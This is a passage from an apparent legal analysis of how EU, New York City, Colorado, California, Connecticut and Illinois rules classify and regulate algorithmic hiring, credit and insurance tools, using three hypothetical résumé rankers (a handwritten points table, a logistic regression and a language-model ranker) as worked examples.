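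In paragraph 42, the Commission treats use "in consolidated manner for many years" as one sign that a system does not go beyond basic data processing. That seems to fit credit scoring, where lenders have used logistic regression for decades. It also fits insurance, where firms have used generalised linear models (GLMs) since the 1980s, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU’s AI Act* (2026). A GLM multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Logistic regression is one kind of GLM.

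It is unclear whether the method or the particular system has to be old. If the method counts, nearly every traditional scorecard qualifies, but so do the early medical expert systems that the Commission classes as AI. If the particular system counts, a scorecard that a bank fits next year does not qualify, even though its formula is decades old. B's vendor has a further difficulty, since long use in lending does not show long use in hiring. ICCL considers age irrelevant, and recital 12 does not refer to it. The Commission calls long use only an indication, and relying on it alone seems unwise.

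Actuaries have made a more detailed case. The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) illustrates it with a model of motor-insurance claims:

log(expected claims) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × mileage + 0.180 × regional class + 0.140 × vehicle class

Anyone can read off the effect of each fact. Adding 20 years to a driver's age subtracts 0.5 from the logarithm of expected claims, which multiplies expected claims by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. All else equal, a driver 20 years older therefore has about 39% fewer expected claims. The association fitted a neural network to the same invented data and got an irregular pattern that no one could read this way.

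The association concludes that generalised linear models (GLMs) lack autonomy, adaptiveness and inference. This is a weak reading of Article 3(1), because adaptiveness is optional and the Commission's test for autonomy is easy to meet. The association stresses that experts specify the equation, but the weights are statistical estimates from data, and recital 12 describes inference as deriving models from data. The transparency of GLMs is a reason to think they carry less risk, but Article 3(1) does not mention transparency.

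The actuaries' point about incentives is better. If the law treats a readable GLM like a neural network, an insurer loses one reason to prefer the GLM. But excluding regression would spare firms from AI Act duties even when their models learned from biased records, as Version B may have done.

The European Central Bank (2026) avoids most of these problems by arguing about risk. In an opinion of 13 March 2026, it asked legislators to exclude GLMs expressly from the high-risk category when banks use them for credit scoring. It reasoned that these models are fully explainable and that banks already use them under close supervision. The exclusion would not apply where a GLM is part of a more complex AI system.

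### Requests and rulings since the guidelines

EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, initially took the guidelines to mean that the Act might affect insurers less than expected. By April 2026 it wanted legislators to exclude GLMs under human supervision from the high-risk rules for life and health insurance, as the Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA’s call to clarify the application* (2026) describes. It asked for the same treatment for generalised additive models, which replace a GLM's straight-line effects with smooth curves. Neither EIOPA nor the central bank would have needed to ask if paragraph 42 had clearly removed regression from the Act.

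Industry also feared that the Commission might retreat from its interpretation. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), written for about 2,500 financial firms, refers to "indications" that the EU's AI Office was reconsidering it, but gives no details. It also mentions "interpretative difficulties" among some national supervisors.

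The committee proposes judging the whole system instead of the method. A stand-alone regression would fall outside the definition, but the same regression might be part of an AI system if other components generate its inputs or change its weights in ways that shape the decision. Suppose the vendor of Version A adds a language model that reads each résumé and estimates the applicant's years of relevant experience. People still wrote the points table, but the model's estimate can now decide an applicant's rank. Even under the committee's approach, the vendor would struggle to call the combined product ordinary software.

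Some lawyers doubt that the definition matters much. Linklaters' *EU*, a note on the guidelines, argues that sophisticated products in heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI, and that elsewhere the question is largely academic. That is true of Version C, but it is less convincing for credit scoring and for life and health insurance, which are on the Act's high-risk list but can be done with simple statistical models.

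The July 2026 amendment, which Parliament and the Council adopted in June, did not end the dispute. EIOPA was still pressing the Commission on 10 July with its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). Four days later, in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe asked the Commission to state in the guidelines on high-risk systems that traditional actuarial methods are not AI.

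As of December 2026, neither the Court of Justice nor a national authority appears to have published a decision on whether a regression model is an AI system. Villalobos-Quesada could not settle the question for SPIDeRR, a logistic regression that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the questions, and the model learned its weights during training. She found that it involved inference during development but very little in use, and that it did not exactly match any of the Commission's examples of excluded systems.

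One could argue that the finished product should count for more, because the Act regulates what firms put on the market. She thinks this argument is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that an element may appear in only one phase, and the Commission's emphasis on the building phase makes it harder still. A vendor of Version B that relies on paragraph 42 therefore risks its national authority reading the paragraph as ICCL does.

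## Testing how far a tool influences a decision under US state and city law

Several American laws largely avoid the EU's dispute over regression because whether they apply depends less on how software works than on how much its output counts in a decision about a person. Two employers using the same résumé ranker can have different legal duties to applicants if one relies on the score and the other barely looks at it.

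The laws differ in how much a tool must influence a decision to be covered, and the table lists them roughly from the most demanding test to the least. New York City's wording comes from *Local Law 144 of 2021* and the city's 2023 rule applying it. Colorado's comes from *Senate Bill 26-189*. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and O'Melveny's *State AI Regulatory Landscape Continues to Evolve with Passage of New Laws* (2026) describes California's civil-rights regulations. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) covers Connecticut and Illinois.

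| Law | Influence required | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | The business decides on the output "without human involvement" | Notice before use, access to information, opt-out or human appeal |
| New York City Local Law 144 and 2023 rule | The output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions | Yearly bias audit with published results, notice |
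| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | The output is a substantial factor that materially influences an employment decision | Written notice |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The output is more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor and affects the outcome | Notice, explanation of adverse outcomes, correction of data, human review |
| California civil-rights regulations | The system makes or facilitates an employment decision | Existing discrimination law, including record-keeping |
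| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | The employer uses AI for a covered employment purpose | Notice, no discriminatory effect |

### New York City's three-part test

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. According to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a product is an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) only if it uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI; helps with an employment decision; and substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making.

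The 2023 rule narrows the law's broad-sounding condition on technique. A computer must "at least in part" identify the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters, in order to make the prediction or classification more accurate. Version A of the résumé tool fails this condition because people chose every number in the points table. In Version B, people chose the three facts and the regression set their weights. B's vendor could argue that the computer must pick the inputs as well as the weights, since the rule joins them with "and". That argument is weak because the rule includes the words "in part" and the law names statistical modeling.

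B's vendor would have had a better argument under an earlier draft of the rule, which required developers to refine the inputs and parameters through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data. Both methods check a model on cases held back from the fitting. The law firm Proskauer notes that the final rule dropped that condition. One commenter, in a submission on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, asked the city to narrow its definition by striking "statistical modelling" and adopting the federal definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), under which B's status is unclear.

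An "employment decision" includes screening, which the rule defines as determining whether a candidate should advance. A candidate is someone who has applied for a specific job, so the law does not require an audit when an employer runs the same tool over a bank of old résumés to decide whom to invite to apply.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review conclude that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the most significant factor in the decision or the only one. If an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the final mark, an interview 30% and references 30%, the score outweighs each of the others, so the employer needs an audit. If the employer instead weights the score at 33%, the interview at 34% and references at 33%, the interview is the heaviest factor, and the employer does not need an audit for this stage.

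The different weights may not change who gets the job:

| | Tool | Interview | References | Total at 40/30/30 | Total at 33/34/33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Applicant 2 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 64.0 | 66.8 |

The interviewers preferred Applicant 2, but Applicant 1 wins at both employers because the tool's scores are much further apart than the interview marks. The rule doesn't specify whether "weighted" refers to the stated percentage or to the real effect on the result. It also doesn't define what counts as one criterion, so the first employer could merge the interview and references into a single "human assessment" worth 60% and argue that the tool is no longer the most heavily weighted criterion.

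An employer that needs an audit must ensure that an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year, though the vendor may arrange this. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates across groups. In the rule's example, a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, the group with the highest rate, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The employer must publish these ratios, but Local Law 144 does not require it to act on them, according to the department. An employer that uses a tool without an audit faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. The state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city had not enforced the law effectively.

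### When the tool cuts 500 applications to 30

Suppose the employer with the 33% weight receives 500 applications and interviews only the 30 with the highest scores. Its weights apply only to the choice among those 30. The other 470 applicants never had an interview or a reference check, so the score was the only factor in their rejection. Local Law 144 therefore covers this employer. The rule gives a nearly identical example, in which an employer needs an audit even if it uses the tool only "to screen at an early point in the application process".

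The running example is a little harder because nobody sets a cut-off. The recruiter reads the ranked list from the top and stops after 30. The ranking alone determined which résumés nobody read, and that looks like relying solely on the output, though the employer could argue that the tool rejected no one and that the recruiter was free to read on. To stay outside the law, the employer would have to have a person look at all 500 résumés or choose the 30 on some other ground, such as a licence that the job requires.

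Large employers routinely face this situation. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, about 29 per post, and needed data analytics to process them.

### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was one of the first broad state laws on AI and was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026. After criticism, particularly from the technology industry, legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026 in an August 2025 special session, according to the law firm Cooley. In March 2026 a working group led by the governor's office proposed a full replacement for the act.

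The AI company xAI also sued to block the act. In April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment by the states. The replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado never implemented the 2024 act. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the xAI case was still open and enforcement was on hold.

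SB 26-189 imposes narrower duties than the 2024 act but covers more software. Lawyers usually call the new act narrower, which is true only of its duties. The 2024 act applied only to systems that met its OECD-style definition of AI. SB 26-189 covers any "technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output", such as scores and rankings, if the output helps someone decide about an individual. That description includes both handwritten points tables and neural networks.

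Under Colorado's 2024 act, a system had to be a "substantial factor" in the decision, which meant only that it assisted the decision and could alter it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. Under the new act, the output must be more than a de minimis factor and must actually affect the outcome, which Mondaq calls a higher bar. The difference may be small in practice, because the new act lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can affect an outcome.

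Like the old act, the new one exempts a list of everyday technologies. It exempts spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning or language models. Version A's points table is therefore probably exempt if the vendor sells it as a spreadsheet that recruiters fill in and interpret, an option that B and C lack. The table is probably ADMT if the vendor sells the same numbers as an online service that returns a ranking.

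Vendors are likely to use two further exclusions in the new act. The first covers tools that people use solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review. The second covers software that converses or answers questions in plain language, provided that nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and that its usage policy forbids such use. The company that trained the language model inside Version C might rely on the second exclusion, but C's vendor can't, because it sells the product for hiring.

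SB 26-189 drops the 2024 act's requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments, along with its duty of care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers must still give deployers documentation on training data, limitations and proper use. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology, and after an adverse outcome they have thirty days to explain what part it played. A rejected applicant can correct wrong facts but not a score or prediction, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the first fiscal year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

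### What Colorado may count as material influence

The act lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" through rules. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two versions, which differ in what counts as de minimis. Under the trivial-impact version, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", no matter how much more the other factors mattered. Under the substantial-factor version, a factor can be de minimis if independent factors "played a significantly larger role".

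Under both versions, the department would first presume material influence if an output such as a score concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviews it or uses it to screen what he or she sees, and the decision matches it. The firm can then produce evidence to the contrary.

Suppose the employer with the 33% weight hires the highest scorer. The trivial-impact version would very likely cover it, because a third of the final mark is not trivial. To avoid coverage, the employer would need evidence such as a record showing that the interviewers reached their own judgment before they saw the score. Under the substantial-factor version, it could argue that the interview and references, at 67% together, counted for much more than the tool. Even the employer with the 40% weight could try that argument. It might then need an audit in New York City but have no duties in Colorado for the same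 final decision, although Colorado's statutory threshold looks lower.

The presumption clearly applies to the 470 applicants whose applications nobody read. Under the trivial-impact draft, however, the evidence accepted in rebuttal includes proof that the decision-maker "did not view the ADMT output", and a recruiter who receives only the 30 surviving résumés may never see a score. The department probably did not intend to exempt this case, since the presumption expressly includes outputs used for screening, but it should make that explicit in the final text. The substantial-factor draft avoids the problem because the firm must show that someone reviewed substantial other information.

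SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the department for a stronger form of the substantial-factor version and to accept that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. If that phrase includes dropping applicants before anyone reads their files, the law would not cover the cut from 500 applicants to 30. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's and asked for tighter rules.

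The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, keeping the start date of 1 January 2027 and promising to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding, and asked the department to narrow the presumption of influence. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules. The department does not appear to have published final rules by early December 2026. The act requires rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January, but rules on material influence are optional.

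### California, Connecticut and Illinois

California's privacy regulations also take effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike Colorado's law, they apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

A business in California uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if the output substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves whatever the tool suggests doesn't meet the second condition. A trained recruiter who studies the top 30 of 500 résumés probably does, so the tool would not be ADMT for those applicants. It probably would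 be for the other 470, because no one analysed their information. Even when a tool is ADMT, the business need not offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

An employer that avoids the privacy regulations by adding a human reviewer still has to follow California's civil-rights regulations. These regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated systems that make or facilitate employment decisions. Evidence that the employer tested for bias may help its defence.

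Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 combines the terms of Colorado's two statutes: the output must be a "substantial factor" in an employment decision and "materially influence" it. The notice duties begin on 1 October 2027 and do not extend to lending, housing or other fields. Employers need not commission an audit, and applicants get no right to human review. It is hard to say whether a 33% weight is substantial under Connecticut's test, whereas New York City's rule, despite its faults, lets an employer calculate whether a tool is covered.

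In Illinois, the type of software matters again. Since January 2026, employers there have had to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment decisions. They may not use it in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. The Washington Legal Foundation calls the state's definition of AI expansive. Illinois postponed its detailed rules in June 2026, so employers must give notice without official instructions on when or how.

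### The three résumé tools under each law

In the table's example, the recruiter receives 500 applications and reads only the top 30, and the employer is large enough for California's privacy regulations to apply.

| Law | A: handwritten points | B: logistic regression | C: language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Not covered | Covered, on the better reading | Covered |
| Colorado | Covered, unless sold as an exempt spreadsheet | Covered | Covered |
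| California privacy | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| California civil rights | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Illinois | Doubtful | Probably covered | Covered |

A may fall outside the New York City and Illinois laws however the vendor packages it, because both laws cover only tools that use certain techniques. Only B needs an audit in New York City, even though A and B can rank every applicant in the same order, as in the earlier example where a degree was worth six points.

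Some answers change if a trained recruiter reads all 500 applications and gives the score a third of the weight. B and C then fall outside New York City's law, and all three versions fall outside California's privacy regulations. The result in Colorado depends on which standard the department adopts. The answers stay the same under California's civil-rights regulations and in Illinois.

C's vendor could also remove the score and keep the written paragraph. In Colorado, a plain summary of a résumé for human review is outside the act. But under the department's draft, "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" counts as an inference that can influence a decision. Calling an applicant "a strong leader" would be such an inference, but saying that the applicant "managed a team of six for four years" would not.

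### Arguments for and against tests of influence

The best argument for these tests is that they follow the harm. An applicant whose résumé nobody opened has lost the same chance whether a regression or a committee chose the weights. A test of influence without a condition on technique also covers simple statistics, so lenders and insurers in Colorado gain little from arguing about whether a regression is AI. (Most insurers there have a separate regime for their insurance business.)

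Some businesses think such tests cover too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Colorado that its draft rules could cover ordinary business activity that the statute was never meant to reach. A commenter in New York objected that an employer that measures skills with software needs an audit, while a recruiter who spends ten seconds on a CV and follows a hunch does not. He has a point about consistency, but discrimination law covers the recruiter too, and a flawed tool repeats the same error across every application it scores.

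The more serious weakness is that the employer controls the facts that decide the result. It sets the weights, decides how many applications a person reads and keeps the records of both. In New York City, moving a few percentage points of weight from the score to the interview is enough to change the result. Rules that depend on human involvement also encourage firms to appoint a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the tool. To try to deal with this, Colorado's drafts include tests of whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or recorded a judgment before seeing the output. These tests are sensible, but outsiders can't check whether they are met. A tool's influence is easier to judge when it makes an early cut, because one need only establish whether the employer had anyone read the rejected applications.

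Vendors often can't know how much a customer relies on their product, so Colorado bases a developer's duties on how it marketed, configured or licensed the tool, which outsiders can at least partly see. This leaves a gap, because a vendor could sell a ranking tool "for information only" and owe its customers no documentation. An employer that relies on the ranking must still explain a rejection, but it has to name the tool's version and data sources only to the extent that the vendor supplied them.

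## Testing whether a system is high-risk in the EU, and whether an exemption holds

Under the AI Act, a system's influence on a decision also matters, but only when a provider claims an exemption. The test in Article 6 starts with what the provider intends the system to do. A résumé ranker is therefore high-risk in the EU even if recruiters carefully read every application, a practice that can keep it outside New York City's audit law.

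A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The most detailed guidance on both routes is the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have adopted one by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, but Article 80 of the Act requires authorities to use them when they re-examine an exemption, so a provider needs good reasons to depart from them.

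### AI in regulated products

Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, to be high-risk on this basis, an AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one. The product law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale.

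The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, narrowed the first condition. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that serves only convenience, performance or non-safety quality control does not qualify. For example, lift software that detects a hand between the doors is a safety component, but software that predicts where the lift will be called next is only a convenience.

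However, a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider can choose how to describe a component's purpose but not what happens when it breaks, so this part of the definition is harder to avoid.

The amendment also excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. It moves machinery largely out of the AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. These changes help manufacturers, but in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke warned that the Commission reads the conformity-assessment condition broadly, so more AI in regulated products may be high-risk than businesses had assumed.

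### The listed uses

Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the eight areas in the amended Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches a specific use listed in the annex.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a system is on the list. The list includes scoring people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. It does not include assessing a company's credit from its balance sheet, because it refers to natural persons. It includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for motor insurance. The German actuaries' model of motor claims would therefore not be on the list even if it counted as AI.

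For employment, the list covers systems intended for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Under the European Commission's draft interpretation, this includes a tool that appreciably influences the process, for instance by ranking some applications higher, even if it doesn't decide who gets the job. The draft also includes a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for customers. It excludes a program that helps an applicant rewrite a CV, because the applicant controls the program and the employer never sees its advice.

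### Intended purpose and why marketing counts

Marketing counts towards a system's intended purpose because the Act's definition names promotional and sales materials. This makes practical sense because buyers learn what a product is for largely from brochures and demonstrations. If only the contract counted, a vendor could demonstrate a system as a hiring tool and then disclaim that use in the small print.

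Suppose the vendor of Version C, the résumé ranker built on a language model, renames it a "document insight assistant" and bans hiring uses in its terms of service, but its website still shows a recruiter sorting applicants. Under the European Commission's draft, the product remains high-risk because its overall presentation promotes the use that the terms exclude. A limit on use counts only if it is clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

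If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where the system can perform them and they are reasonably foreseeable.

This part of the draft is open to challenge because the Act ties intended purpose to what the provider specifies, and separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. A provider that never mentions hiring has not obviously specified it. But if providers could exclude a use by not mentioning it, they would benefit from vague marketing. The draft may also make staff training harder, because employees who already confuse intended use with hypothetical misuse would have to consider some foreseeable uses but not others.

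### Linked systems and human review

A vendor might try to avoid high-risk classification by splitting Version C into three modules that separately extract facts from résumés, compare them with the job advertisement and sort the results. The first module might qualify for an exemption if sold alone. The European Commission would judge the three together, because their joint output influences who gets an interview. It takes the same approach to AI agents that work through linked actions. A module can keep its own exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the examination of individual cases.

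Human review does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change the purpose for which the provider supplies the system. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can hardly be a reason to treat a system as not high-risk. A provider may cite the human role only to help show that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to finished human work.

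### The four conditions for exemption

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, but does not have to measure the risk. The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

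| Condition | Would qualify under the draft | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews; checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Scoring or ranking; marking documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
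| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Pointing an official to the law relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending an outcome for that claim |

The third condition allows the software the largest role. The software can compare a human assessment with earlier ones, but only once that assessment is finished, and a person may then change the assessment after a proper review. Version B, the logistic regression, cannot qualify under this condition because it derives weights from past hiring decisions and scores applicants before anyone has assessed them.

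The Commission's draft is least convincing on search tools. It would exempt a system that organises incoming CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but it treats a sourcing tool as high-risk if it returns a shortlist of profiles matching criteria that recruiters enter, such as years of experience. Yet most search tools put the best matches first, so a recruiter who reads only the first page of results is effectively using a shortlist. A vendor could exploit this by selling a ranking tool as a searchable database. The better reading is that a database loses the exemption once it orders people by suitability, since the Commission excludes ranking from narrow procedural tasks.

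Function also matters more than product type in the draft's example of software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter has already set the tasks and qualifications, the software performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply if the software determines which qualifications the job needs, because it can then affect who is eligible.

### The bar on profiling

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or economic situation.

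Any AI system processes data automatically, so whether it profiles people depends on whether the data are personal and whether the system uses them to evaluate the person. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict how they will behave is. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions. Such a tool could normally meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions.

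The bar removes much of the exemption's apparent value in hiring, credit and benefits, where the usual reason to buy AI is to evaluate people. The uses still exempt are mostly clerical, such as filing, scheduling and checking documents. Osborne Clarke also thinks the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

### Version C, step by step

1. **AI system.** Version C uses a language model, so it plainly qualifies.
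2. **Intended purpose.** The vendor sells it to employers to assess and rank applicants.
3. **Regulated product.** None of the product laws in Annex I covers recruitment software.
4. **Listed use.** It analyses job applications and evaluates candidates, which Annex III names. The Commission's first example of a high-risk hiring system is a tool that matches and ranks applicants, even though recruiters can override it.
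5. **Exemption.** Ranking is more than a procedural task. No human assessment exists yet for the tool to improve or compare with earlier ones. A score for a particular applicant is a specific evaluation, so the task is not preparatory.
6. **Profiling.** The tool uses personal data to judge how suitable someone is for a job, which would rule out the exemption even if step 5 had gone the other way.

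Removing the score would not be enough to keep the tool from being high-risk. The Commission counts "qualitative judgements" as evaluation, so a tool that writes a paragraph calling an applicant a strong match is still high-risk. A version that only displayed each applicant's unaltered employment history might fall outside the list. A summary lies between the two, because the language model selects what to leave out, and a recruiter may never learn of a qualification it omitted.

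If Version B is an AI system, its results are the same from step 2 onwards. Version A, the handwritten points table, probably fails step 1, in which case its vendor has no high-risk duties.

### How many real systems are high-risk

The best-known attempt to count high-risk systems is a 2023 study in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, classified 106 AI systems used in companies. The institute found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but could not classify the remaining 40%. The true high-risk share of that sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

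The 2023 figures cannot be used to estimate how many providers will claim the exemption. The institute worked from a draft of the Act, before legislators had agreed on the four conditions for exemption, and its sample was not meant to represent every system on the market. The 40% is more informative than the 18%, because it measures how often people with time and expertise could not reach an answer from the legal text. The Commission's worked examples should settle some of those cases, particularly in hiring.

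### When another firm takes on the provider's duties

The firm that built a system is not always the one that must answer for it. Under Article 25, an employer, importer or other firm takes on the provider's duties in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
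- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that sells Version C under its own brand is in the first situation. The third situation could affect far more firms. If an employer pastes résumés into a general chat assistant and asks it to rank the applicants, even though its maker has clearly excluded use in hiring, the employer has arguably given the assistant a new purpose. It would then be the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to test and document software it did not build. It is unclear whether such ordinary use counts as changing the purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

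When a new provider takes over, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The European Union spelled out this duty in July 2026. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If the maker of a chat assistant clearly bans high-risk uses and its marketing is consistent with the ban, the ban can therefore help keep the assistant out of the high-risk category and leave an employer that ignores it to comply without the maker's help.

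Version C's vendor is the provider of the ranking tool from the start, and the company that trained the language model supplies a component. The two must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Since the amendment, authorities can fine firms that break this duty or the duty to help a new provider.

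### What the provider must record

The European Commission expects the written assessment supporting an exemption to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which exemption condition it meets, and why it does not profile people.

In 2025 the Commission proposed to delete the duty to register exempted systems in the EU database. Parliament and the Council kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they removed from the form the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is on sale. A rejected applicant will still be able to find out that a vendor claimed the exemption and under which condition, but the reasoning will be available only if someone with the power to demand the full assessment asks for it.

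A provider that concludes its system has no listed use does not have to record or register anything under Article 6. The difference between an unlisted use and an exempt one can be slight. The Commission treats a tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording as unlisted, but an interview scheduler as listed and exempt, so only the scheduler's provider has to register. A firm with a borderline product therefore has a reason to argue that its use is unlisted, even when it would probably qualify for the exemption.

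### How authorities can challenge a classification

A market surveillance authority must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk, following the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. A provider that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine under this procedure by complying in time, but one that misclassified its system to circumvent the rules faces a fine regardless.

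Intent will often be hard to prove, and the provider's written assessment is likely to be the main evidence. A carefully argued assessment may protect a firm even when the conclusion is wrong, but one that ignores the firm's own advertising would count against the firm.

The Act's top fine applies only to prohibited practices. Article 99 caps fines for breaches of most provider duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two, and the amendment extended this to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps.

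National authorities will supervise Version C because one company made the language model and another built the ranking tool. If the model's developer sold its own résumé ranker, the Commission's AI Office alone would supervise the developer as provider. A national authority that suspected the ranker was wrongly classified could ask the AI Office to act, and the Office would have to answer within four months. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand explanations of how a system works and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a firm that refuses to cooperate.

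Article 80 is also limited to systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3). Authorities can use the EU database to choose which of those to check, but they cannot use it to find a product whose maker decided that it was not AI or had no listed high-risk use. They would have to find such products through complaints, the firm's marketing or their own investigations.

### Dates and products already on sale

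The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Those dates have been postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Until the rules apply, authorities cannot enforce high-risk duties against a provider that misclassifies its system.

The delay could also let more products stay outside the rules. The European Union clarified that the exception for older systems applies to a whole type and model. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of Version C in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exception ends when the vendor significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

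This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, but a product like C is difficult to keep unchanged. Its language model supplier may replace the old model with a new one, and applicants could then get quite different scores from the same instruction. That looks like a significant change in design, although the vendor may argue that it replaced only a component. The amendment does not define "significant", so the vendor will have to make that judgment first as well.

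## Testing whether a model counts as general-purpose or frontier

Version C of the résumé tool runs on a language model that another company trained, and that company may have its own duties. These depend on the model's size and capabilities, whether or not anyone uses it for hiring. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all measure size by training compute, counted in FLOP. The three states also apply their heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above a set amount.

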